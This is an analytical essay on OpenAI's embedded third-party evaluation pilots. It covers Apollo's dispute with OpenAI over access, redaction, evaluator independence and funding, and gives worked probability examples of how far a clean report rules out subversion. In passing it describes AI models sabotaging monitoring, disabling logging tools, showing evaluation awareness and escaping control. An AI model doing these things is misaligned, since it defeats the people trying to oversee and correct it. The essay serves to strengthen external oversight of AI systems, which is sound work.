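Specialist writers did better. Lorica put the redactions, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the lower figure of 1.4 in the second paragraph, and still considered the central finding significant. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both put the redactions in their headlines, though Brinsa overstated the problem by adding that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". METR had published its benchmark analysis, including the choices that weakened its case. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* had taken similar care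 with Apollo's September results, reporting both the fall in falsified data and the rise in evaluation awareness.

Even careful readers can draw firmer conclusions than the published evidence supports. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. An estimate near two, with 1.3 and 3 both plausible, can't show whether Anthropic is above or below that threshold, though the evidence missing from the public version might have shown it.

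Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported the range, regretted the redactions, and wrote that METR's report had moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner. Those people may well be right, but they changed their minds partly because of evidence that only METR and Anthropic had seen.

A summary of redactions at the top of a report evidently isn't enough to get the limit into a news story. Apollo could put the most important limit in the same sentence as the finding. For example, METR might have written that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind that judgement. A reporter could still leave out the limit, but would have to do it knowingly.

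## The December 2026 dispute over how much Apollo may examine

Apollo publicly described a limit on its work before its first report. By 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained on social media that OpenAI took "the full scope of our assessment" to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". On 5 December Faisal reported that the two sides were still talking. The statements quoted in the press are too brief for outsiders to tell who is right.

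### How the dispute unfolded

- **12 September:** Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".
- **16 November:** OpenAI announced the pilots and listed what Apollo would receive. On the same day Altman told a Semafor conference that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable".
- **18 November:** NPR reported researchers' criticism of the pilots and OpenAI's reply that it expected to deepen the relationships.
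- **28 November:** Mowshowitz hoped that OpenAI would use the pilots as a bridge to the access Altman had promised.
- **4 December:** EconoTimes reported Meinke's complaint at 21:19 UTC, along with criticism from the safety group Nightingale.
- **5 December:** Faisal reported Chen's reply, quoted a memo by Nightingale, and included a comment that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had made to Axios.

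Neither news report gives a date for Meinke's post. EconoTimes doesn't mention Chen's reply, so Chen may have answered after its story came out.

### "Full scope" and "initial access"

Meinke and Chen may be describing the same offer. If OpenAI planned to start Apollo on one part of one model's training and add more later, Chen could fairly say that Meinke had mistaken the first step for the whole assessment. But Meinke would also have a point if OpenAI had not firmly promised the next step, because access without a set date is much less useful to an evaluator with only four months.

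In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen did not say what the initial access was. Naming something Meinke had left out, such as a second model or the monitoring records, would have made the denial more useful. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep the details confidential, but it had already published a list of materials in November and could have confirmed that the list still applied without revealing anything new.

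The scope was still open, which is a little surprising because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had signed agreements with all four assessors by 16 November. Meinke complained that OpenAI had "interpreted" the scope narrowly, which suggests that the two sides read the same agreement differently. Chen's mention of continuing discussions suggests instead that the agreement left some decisions for later. The second explanation fits the protocols in OpenAI's announcement, which include a section called "Scoping and iteration".

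Settling details during a pilot is normal, but it puts the evaluator in a weak position because the company announces the evaluator's involvement and gains some credibility from it before the two agree on what the evaluator will see.

Delay also favours OpenAI. If Apollo's four-month pilot began on the day of the announcement, 18 of about 120 days had passed by 4 December. If the talks lasted another month, about 40% of the pilot would be over before Apollo knew what it could examine. Apollo may have started later, or OpenAI may extend the pilot, but neither organisation has said so in the statements quoted.

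### From Altman's pledge to the reported scope

Altman did not define "employee-like access". Apollo Research understood the companies' September commitments to cover training, evaluation and deployment. On that reading, the access shrank twice:

| | September commitments, as Apollo understood them | OpenAI's November list for the first stage | Meinke's description in December |
|---|---|---|---|
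| Models | Not specified | Selected public and unreleased models | One model |
| Training | Employee-like access | Selected checkpoints, relevant data and records of interventions | One part |
| Evaluations | Employee-like access | Relevant results, with tools and computing power for new tests | Apparently out of scope |
| Internal use | Employee-like access | Monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged | Apparently out of scope |

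The last two columns conflict most clearly on the number of models. OpenAI may choose which models to provide, but it promised "public and unreleased models", and a single model can't be both public and unreleased. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced, even for the first stage.

Other differences are harder to judge. Meinke was describing the scope of the assessment, or which questions Apollo may pursue, rather than the materials it receives. OpenAI could in principle hand over monitoring records but allow Apollo to use them only to study that one part of training. Faisal infers from Meinke's comments that Apollo's evaluators have less insight into OpenAI's work than they expected when they signed up.

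"One part" could also mean many things, such as a major reinforcement learning run or a short stage that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. METR's alignment assessment also covers a single run, but that access fits its task, which is to look for misaligned behaviour in that run. Apollo took on four claims, only one of which is about training, so the same restriction would weaken Apollo's evaluation far more.

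### What Apollo could still assess

Apollo's job is to verify or falsify OpenAI's claims. If Meinke's description is right and OpenAI does not widen the scope, Apollo would find it much harder to verify those claims than to falsify them.

Apollo could assess the claim that training did not reward subversion better than any other claim. Finding one task that rewarded a model for switching off a monitor would have disproved the claim, whatever happened in the rest of training, but if the team found no such task, it would have learned little about the parts of training it had not seen.

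A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a reader learns when Apollo examines only a small part of a model's training. In the example, the training has eight parts, and the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them rewarded subversion, with each part equally likely to be the one. If Apollo examines one part, misses nothing, and finds no problem, the reader should lower the estimate only to about 18%. If Apollo examined six parts with the same result, the estimate would drop to about 6%. Even 18% may be too low if OpenAI picked the part it was most confident about.

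Apollo could partly assess the claim about evaluations if it could run its own tests on checkpoints from the part of training it sees. This would resemble the pre-release testing Apollo has done for years, but with more time. However, a mid-training checkpoint is imperfect evidence about the finished model, because later training can change how a model behaves. Apollo would also learn nothing directly about OpenAI's other models. If it received only training records and could not run tests, it could check whether subversion appeared in those records, but not whether a strong evaluation would elicit it.

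Apollo could not assess the claim about internal use, because training records only show what a model did on training tasks. Internal use is the work that OpenAI's staff give the model, such as writing research code. Apollo could disprove the claim only if an employee happened to mention an incident, and it would then need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before publishing. This would be the most serious loss, because outsiders have almost no other way to find out what a company's models do internally.

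Apollo could check the claim about detectable reasoning by reading the chains of thought in the training records to see whether they revealed what the model was doing. It would also need to test the monitors to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect that behavior. A model's reasoning might become harder to read in later training, so a good result would apply only to the part of training Apollo had examined.

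Apollo could therefore still write its first report, on training incentives, but with a much narrower conclusion. Its second report, which is supposed to cover evaluations, internal deployment and detectability, might consist largely of questions Apollo could not assess. That would be frustrating to read, but more honest than a report that switched to other topics without saying so.

If Chen is right that this was only initial access, some of these losses may be temporary. But a plan to begin with training would not explain why Apollo should see only one part of one model's training, or why it should start without the monitoring systems that OpenAI promised for the first stage.

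### Nightingale's criticism and OpenAI's answer

Nightingale, whose founder Sydney Von Arx had criticised the pilots in November, took Apollo's side. It argued in its memo that OpenAI was offering Apollo less access than it had announced in November, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise. It concluded that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

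Nightingale is right about the comparison with Altman's promise, which anyone can check against public documents. OpenAI limited Apollo to selected materials and approved employees from the start. The comparison with the announcement is less certain because it depends on what OpenAI offered Apollo in private. The quoted passages don't show whether Nightingale had its own information about the offer or relied on Apollo's account. The memo may therefore add an argument to Meinke's statement without independently confirming it.

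EconoTimes reports Nightingale's conclusion more mildly, saying the limits "could" leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. That wording fits the claim about training, where Apollo might still find a problem. Nightingale's stronger wording is justified for internal use if Meinke's description is accurate.

OpenAI made its statement to NPR about missing standards before the dispute, so it was not replying to Meinke. The statement also doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI gave Apollo less than it announced, because that can be judged against OpenAI's own list. If Meinke is right, the promise to deepen access is weaker than it seemed, because readers in November would have assumed that access would grow from the level OpenAI had just announced, and it began below that level.

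When Axios asked about Meinke's comments, Friar gave a more general answer, saying that OpenAI had "leaned into safety and walked the walk on it". OpenAI deserves some credit because, as Mowshowitz points out, nobody was forcing it to invite evaluators in. But Friar also said the company had "actually done it", which is hard to reconcile with Chen's statement that discussions about Apollo's access were still going on.

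The dispute also bears on who should oversee AI companies. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups such as Apollo. Faisal expects lawmakers to grow more sceptical if those groups can't get the access they were promised.

OpenAI may be right that the government lacks expertise. But the dispute shows that even an expert embedded evaluator can only ask for access, while a regulator with the right legal powers could demand it. Before the dispute, Transluce had written that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

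### Whether Apollo's terms cover Meinke's statement

The scope of an assessment is plainly one of the conditions that Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly, and Apollo's announcement did not limit this right to its reports. Based on that wording, Meinke's post looks like an ordinary use of meta-transparency.

The known terms leave the question open, and there are some reasons for doubt. The more detailed terms that Apollo posted on X mostly concern its two reports and don't mention public comments while the work is under way. The scope was also still under negotiation, and a contract could let an evaluator describe the conditions it had accepted but require it to keep offers and counter-offers confidential. OpenAI's 2025 contracts with outside testers treated even the agreed terms as confidential. The right also might not protect an inaccurate description, and Chen disputes the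 accuracy of this one.

Chen expressed disappointment at what he called an "attempt to influence decision making" during the talks. In the remarks Faisal quotes, he did not accuse Apollo of breaking its agreement. This is weak evidence that OpenAI accepted Apollo's right to speak, since a company that did not accept it might still avoid publicly threatening a safety evaluator with legal action.

Meinke probably hoped to influence OpenAI's decision, and there was little wrong with that. If Apollo had saved the complaint for its first report, the public might not have heard about the limit until spring or summer 2027, too late to widen the pilot. Readers would have known how to discount the findings, but Apollo could not have improved them. By speaking in December, Meinke gave OpenAI a reason to offer more access while Apollo could still use it.

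Chen's objection would be stronger if OpenAI had been about to make a better offer. The public had a good reason to know about a scope that prevents Apollo from assessing claims it has publicly agreed to assess, which is much more serious than an ordinary disappointment. Public complaints can still make a company defensive, and an evaluator that publicised every disappointing offer would soon have few hosts, because other developers may hesitate to invite evaluators who might criticise them halfway through a negotiation.

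Apollo may also have been able to object privately through OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Neither news report mentions the committee, so it is unclear whether Apollo had tried this before Meinke posted.

The sentence the press quotes from Meinke would have been more useful if it had specified which stage of training OpenAI had offered, whether the model was public, and what else Apollo had asked for. Apollo could have listed its four claims and, for each one, what it had requested and how OpenAI had responded, much as Transluce plans to do in its final report. Confidentiality might have kept some entries vague. But if Chen still disputed the description, he could have said which entries were wrong, and outsiders could have compared the rest with OpenAI's November list.

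## How a reader outside OpenAI can judge the findings

Readers outside OpenAI can find out who did the work, on what terms, and how much of the relevant activity the evaluators examined, though they can't repeat Apollo's searches or interview the company's engineers. These details help a reader decide how far to rely on a finding, but they don't establish whether it is true.

### The four agreements compared

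Where the table says "unclear", the contract may still cover the point.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about subversion; extent of access in dispute | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Models' internal workings, mainly during training |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
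| Who pays | Unclear, but Apollo generally charges a market rate | Unclear | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Who approves staff | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
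| Contact with employees | Free with approved staff; OpenAI must be involved for others | Unclear | No interviews announced | Works with OpenAI's researchers; other contact unclear |
| Internal-only models | Access to selected unreleased models; publication rules unclear | Unclear | Access to at least one, but no published results | Unclear |
| Who sees the unredacted report | Unclear | Unclear | Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |

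Transluce's agreement may look the most restrictive only because Transluce has published more of its terms than the others. METR or Goodfire could have accepted the same ban on reporting results about internal-only models without announcing it, so an unclear term isn't evidence that an evaluator had more freedom.

The announced scopes of the four assessments don't include the security controls and permissions that limit OpenAI's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least these safeguards, as well as the monitoring of internal agents and the alignment of the company's models. The pilots concentrate on alignment, though Apollo's work touches on monitoring and METR may assess it later. The omission is serious after the Hugging Face incident, because readers could see four reassuring reports and still know little about the controls meant to prevent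 another escape.

Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months might match that pace, but they give only one interval to judge by. A company can replace its main model within months, and a report that found no problems in the old model would then be weak evidence about the new one.

### What AEF-1 requires

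AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is a standard and checklist that gives evaluators a common way to disclose their terms. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025 and states that Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of evaluators that published it. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as early adopters.

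Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard and sets out several of its provisions on independence:

- The company under evaluation must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in it.
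- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors.

Transluce, which takes no fee for the pilot, appears to meet the condition on control. OpenAI decides which staff may take part and which access requests to grant, but this gives it influence over only one of Transluce's projects. There is no sign that OpenAI controls Apollo either. But if OpenAI pays Apollo, a reader would want to know how much of Apollo's income comes from OpenAI before ruling out financial control.

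It is harder to judge which way Goodfire might be biased. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. Anthropic's investment could bias Goodfire against OpenAI, while OpenAI's interest in buying it could have the opposite effect. Outsiders can't tell which influence is stronger.

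Readers can't judge disclosure and outside jobs until the reports are published. Transluce will use the AEF-1 checklist to document its pilot, and METR may do the same, since it used the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. A completed checklist would help, but it would not be an outside certificate, because evaluators fill it in themselves and Transluce chairs the body that wrote the questions.

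Bak-Coleman's best criticism is that the question about employment covers only the present. An evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or is considering a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals usually consider past interests too. *PNAS*, for example, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant.

METR has had both versions of this problem. One person it credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently worked there, and the report's checklist did not mention this. In its study of Anthropic, METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, but disclosed elsewhere in the report that one team member had discussed a job with the company. Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations "captured", which seems too strong for a conflict that METR itself made public. The checklist still needs fixing, because the next evaluator may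 disclose only the conflicts the checklist covers.

### The Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators

In September the Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, which are separate from AEF-1. More than a hundred people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of Transluce and METR. The pilots meet the conditions only in part:

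1. Companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. Transluce seems to satisfy this. Goodfire might not, because debugging OpenAI's training runs looks a lot like other business if OpenAI pays for it.
2. Companies should embed several organisations across a range of serious risks and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI chose four, but the first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards, which leaves out subjects such as biological weapons. It is unclear whether the evaluators may compare notes.
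3. Evaluators should be able to publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which should protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. They should also have prompt, unfiltered contact with the board. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which is much broader. Transluce can reach the Safety and Security Committee, but takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI first.
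4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention protection from lawsuits. OpenAI at least has no fee to withhold from it.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. The pilots clearly fall short of this.

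The Forum isn't neutral about what is reasonable, since its members would do the embedded work and benefit from generous terms. Readers can still apply its condition on redaction by asking whether publishing a missing passage would have harmed one of those critical interests or only revealed something OpenAI preferred to keep private.

### Who pays the evaluators

Apollo Research believes evaluators should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, as larger and better-established industries do. But Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and apart from its evaluation contracts, it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays off that company's evaluation.

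These rules are sensible, but they leave two gaps. A ban on outcome-based pay stops OpenAI from paying more for a favorable result, but Apollo could still hope that such a result would bring another contract. The published rule on financial interests covers the company under evaluation, so an employee with shares in one of its rivals might not have to step aside. The most useful figure Apollo could publish is the share of its income that comes from OpenAI. Losing a customer would be a nuisance if it provided 5% of that income, but could lead to layoffs if it provided 50%.

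Transluce avoids this problem in the pilot by taking no fee, as METR did in its study of Anthropic. But evaluators that take no fee need other funding. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argued that many of the Forum's twelve members depend on wealthy donors and foundations with ties to the AI industry. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it should. But a donor with shares in several AI companies usually has a weaker interest in one favourable report than the company the report is about.

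A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing that company's fee. But the evaluated companies would still provide the money, and they might still choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. The objection also applies to OpenAI's pilots, because OpenAI selected all four assessors.

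OpenAI must also approve the individuals Transluce embeds. Transluce could help readers judge this power by stating in its report how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI turned down.

### Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols for the pilots included conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which require people to wait before moving between conflicting jobs. Such a period protects OpenAI's secrets if it delays evaluators from joining a rival such as Anthropic. It protects readers if it applies to jobs at OpenAI, because an evaluator then can't write a flattering report and immediately start work there.

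A rule that barred evaluators only from joining OpenAI's rivals could make them less independent. If an evaluator could not join another AI company for a year but could join OpenAI immediately, OpenAI would be one of the few places in the industry where they could find work, giving them a good reason not to offend it.

Conflict-of-interest disclosures raise a similar problem. Readers will worry mostly about evaluators' ties to OpenAI, and OpenAI about their ties to its competitors. Disclosures that only OpenAI sees don't help readers, so a good report would list the team's jobs, consulting work, job offers and shareholdings at AI companies over the past few years.

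It should cover close relatives as well. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who founded a company with his sister, gave her his shares, and now evaluates the company while she offers him a job there. None of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a useful compromise for conflicts of interest that are hard to avoid. They let experts with ties to a company discuss a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluation team could likewise let a former OpenAI employee explain the company's systems and leave the conclusions to colleagues. Excluding former employees altogether could make the evaluation worse, because their knowledge might be valuable.

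### The wish to be invited back

A company decides which evaluators to invite back, so it can put pressure even on those it doesn't pay. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this, and METR has admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

But Apollo also has a reason to be rigorous, because an evaluator has little to offer except its judgement. If Apollo cleared a model that later sabotaged OpenAI's monitoring, governments, funders and other AI companies would have less reason to trust its next report. OpenAI also has some interest in protecting Apollo's reputation, since praise from a discredited evaluator would be no use to it.

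But evaluators lose their reputations only over things people discover. Someone would probably discover an invented result eventually. People are much less likely to notice if an evaluator writes "some ambiguous behaviour" where a blunter colleague would have written "two probable attempts at subversion", especially if the transcripts are confidential. OpenAI could also end an evaluator's access within days, whereas damage to the evaluator's reputation might take years or never come. Fabrication therefore seems unlikely, and the more realistic danger is that evaluators soften their wording or give up on a difficult request too soon.

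There is some evidence that evaluators will accept the risk of criticizing a developer publicly. Apollo complained in public less than three weeks into its pilot, and METR published criticism of Anthropic. But outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because they can't see when an evaluator has kept quiet about a problem.

Apollo and METR will both look for problems in training. If they examine the same run, readers can also compare how bluntly they describe it. Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence when they have close ties. Bak-Coleman notes, for instance, that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

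Readers can also compare a report's summary with its body. If the body describes three attempts to disable a logging tool and the summary mentions only "areas for further work", they should trust the body.

### How scope limits a clean result

A clean result means that the evaluators looked for subversion and found none. A hypothetical calculation shows how much the value of that result depends on where they looked.

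Suppose a model has made one attempt at subversion during internal use. Let *f* be the share of relevant activity that Apollo examines, and *d* the chance that Apollo recognises the attempt if it is in that share. Apollo finds the attempt with probability *f* × *d* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *f* × *d*. Assume also no false alarms, so Apollo finds nothing if there was no attempt.

Now take a reader who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of such an attempt. After a clean report, the probability should be:

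0.10 × (1 − *f* × *d*) ÷ [0.10 × (1 − *f* × *d*) + 0.90]

The top line is the chance that there was an attempt and Apollo missed it. The bottom adds the 90% chance that there was nothing to find. With *d* = 0.8, the results are:

| Share examined (*f*) | Chance of missing a real attempt | Probability of an attempt after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 6.3% |
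| 0.9 | 28% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

If Apollo examined a fifth of the activity, its clean report should barely change the reader's estimate. Even if Apollo recognised every attempt it came across (*d* = 1), the probability would fall only to 8.2%. Examining more of the activity would lower it much further if the tests were good. But if Apollo examined 90% of the activity and recognised only 30% of the attempts it came across (*f* = 0.9, *d* = 0.3), the probability would still be 7.5%.

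The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting estimate. Someone who began at 50% should still put the probability at about 46% when *f* = 0.2, and about 22% when *f* = 0.9. A report could reassure people who were already fairly confident in OpenAI and leave its critics worried, even if both groups reason well.

The calculation understates what a small sample can show if subversion is common. If the model had made ten independent attempts, spread evenly across its work, Apollo would miss all of them only about 17% of the time with *f* = 0.2. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of subversion this frequent could lower that to about 1.9% after Apollo found none. A modest random sample with no subversion in it is therefore good evidence against frequent subversion but weak evidence against a rare attempt.

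The 3.0% estimate is too optimistic if Apollo misses the activity that matters most. Suppose Apollo reads 90% of all sessions, but the other 10% come from agents that can change the monitoring system, and there is a 60% chance that any attempt occurs in one of those unread sessions. The effective value of *f* is then 0.4, and the probability after a clean report rises to 7.0%. So *f* has to measure the share of relevant activity that Apollo reads, and a large number of transcripts is not enough to reassure a reader.

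### If the report does not disclose the share

Without *f*, the reader knows only that the answer is between 2.2% and 10%. A reader who thinks *f* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9 should estimate about 5.9%, and would then worry too much if *f* were 0.9 and too little if it were 0.2.

If a report doesn't give the share of activity examined, a reader should usually guess that it was low. An evaluator that examined 90% of the activity would want to say so because it makes the work look thorough, and OpenAI would want readers to know. The missing figure probably means that the share was low or that nobody could measure it. There might be an innocent reason to leave it out, such as that it would reveal how heavily OpenAI uses a secret model. In that case, Apollo could at least say that it removed the figure at OpenAI's request.

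Even a rough description would help. A sentence like "We examined less than a quarter of this model's internal activity" would reveal little about OpenAI's business, and readers could infer from it that the probability is still above 8%.

### What disclosed limits can and cannot do

Disclosing limits keeps readers from concluding more than a result supports. For example, Apollo cautioned readers not to treat GPT-6 Astra's very low rate of falsified data as proof of good alignment. In the calculation, disclosure lets the reader use 8.5% instead of the mistaken 3.0%.

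Disclosing limits can't lower the probability. A reader who learns that Apollo saw only a fifth of the activity can estimate it more accurately, but knows no more about the other four-fifths.

Access doesn't guarantee evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). Apollo might have permission to read every log but time to read only a few. A report should therefore distinguish what the team examined from what it could have examined.

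Evaluators also can't disclose limits they don't know about. Suppose OpenAI gives Apollo a list of ten equally active internal deployments, and Apollo examines nine. Apollo would honestly report a share of 90%, and the reader would arrive at 3.0%. If the list was out of date and OpenAI actually had 45 such deployments, the true share would be 20% and the right answer 8.5%. This could happen without anyone lying, and the reader couldn't detect the error from the report.

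The best protection is for evaluators to check the total independently. They could compare the list of deployments with records of computing use, or ask engineers which systems they expect to see on the list.

### Questions to ask about a report

In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI itself advises that the most useful reports specify what claim a test was set up to support. That is a good place to start:

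1. Which exact claim does the finding support or contradict, and is it the claim OpenAI originally made?
2. Which models, checkpoints, deployments and months did the evaluators examine, and who chose them?
3. What share of the relevant activity was that, and how do the evaluators know the total?
4. How often did their methods catch subversion that they had planted themselves?
5. What tools and instructions did the model have in the tests, and did it show signs of suspecting that they were tests?
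6. If the evaluators found something bad, could it be a false alarm, or behaviour that appears only in very artificial conditions?
7. What did they ask for and not get, including while they were negotiating the agreement?
8. What did OpenAI remove, and did this weaken the conclusion or only readers' ability to check it?
9. How many employees did the evaluators speak to, and did OpenAI decline to attest to anything they learned?
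10. Did any conclusion change after OpenAI read the draft, and why?
11. Who paid for the work, and which team members have recently worked for, advised, invested in or discussed jobs with an AI company?
12. Has anyone outside OpenAI's management and the evaluator's own staff read the unredacted version?
13. What would the evaluators have needed to see to conclude that OpenAI's claim was false, and could they have seen it with the access they had?
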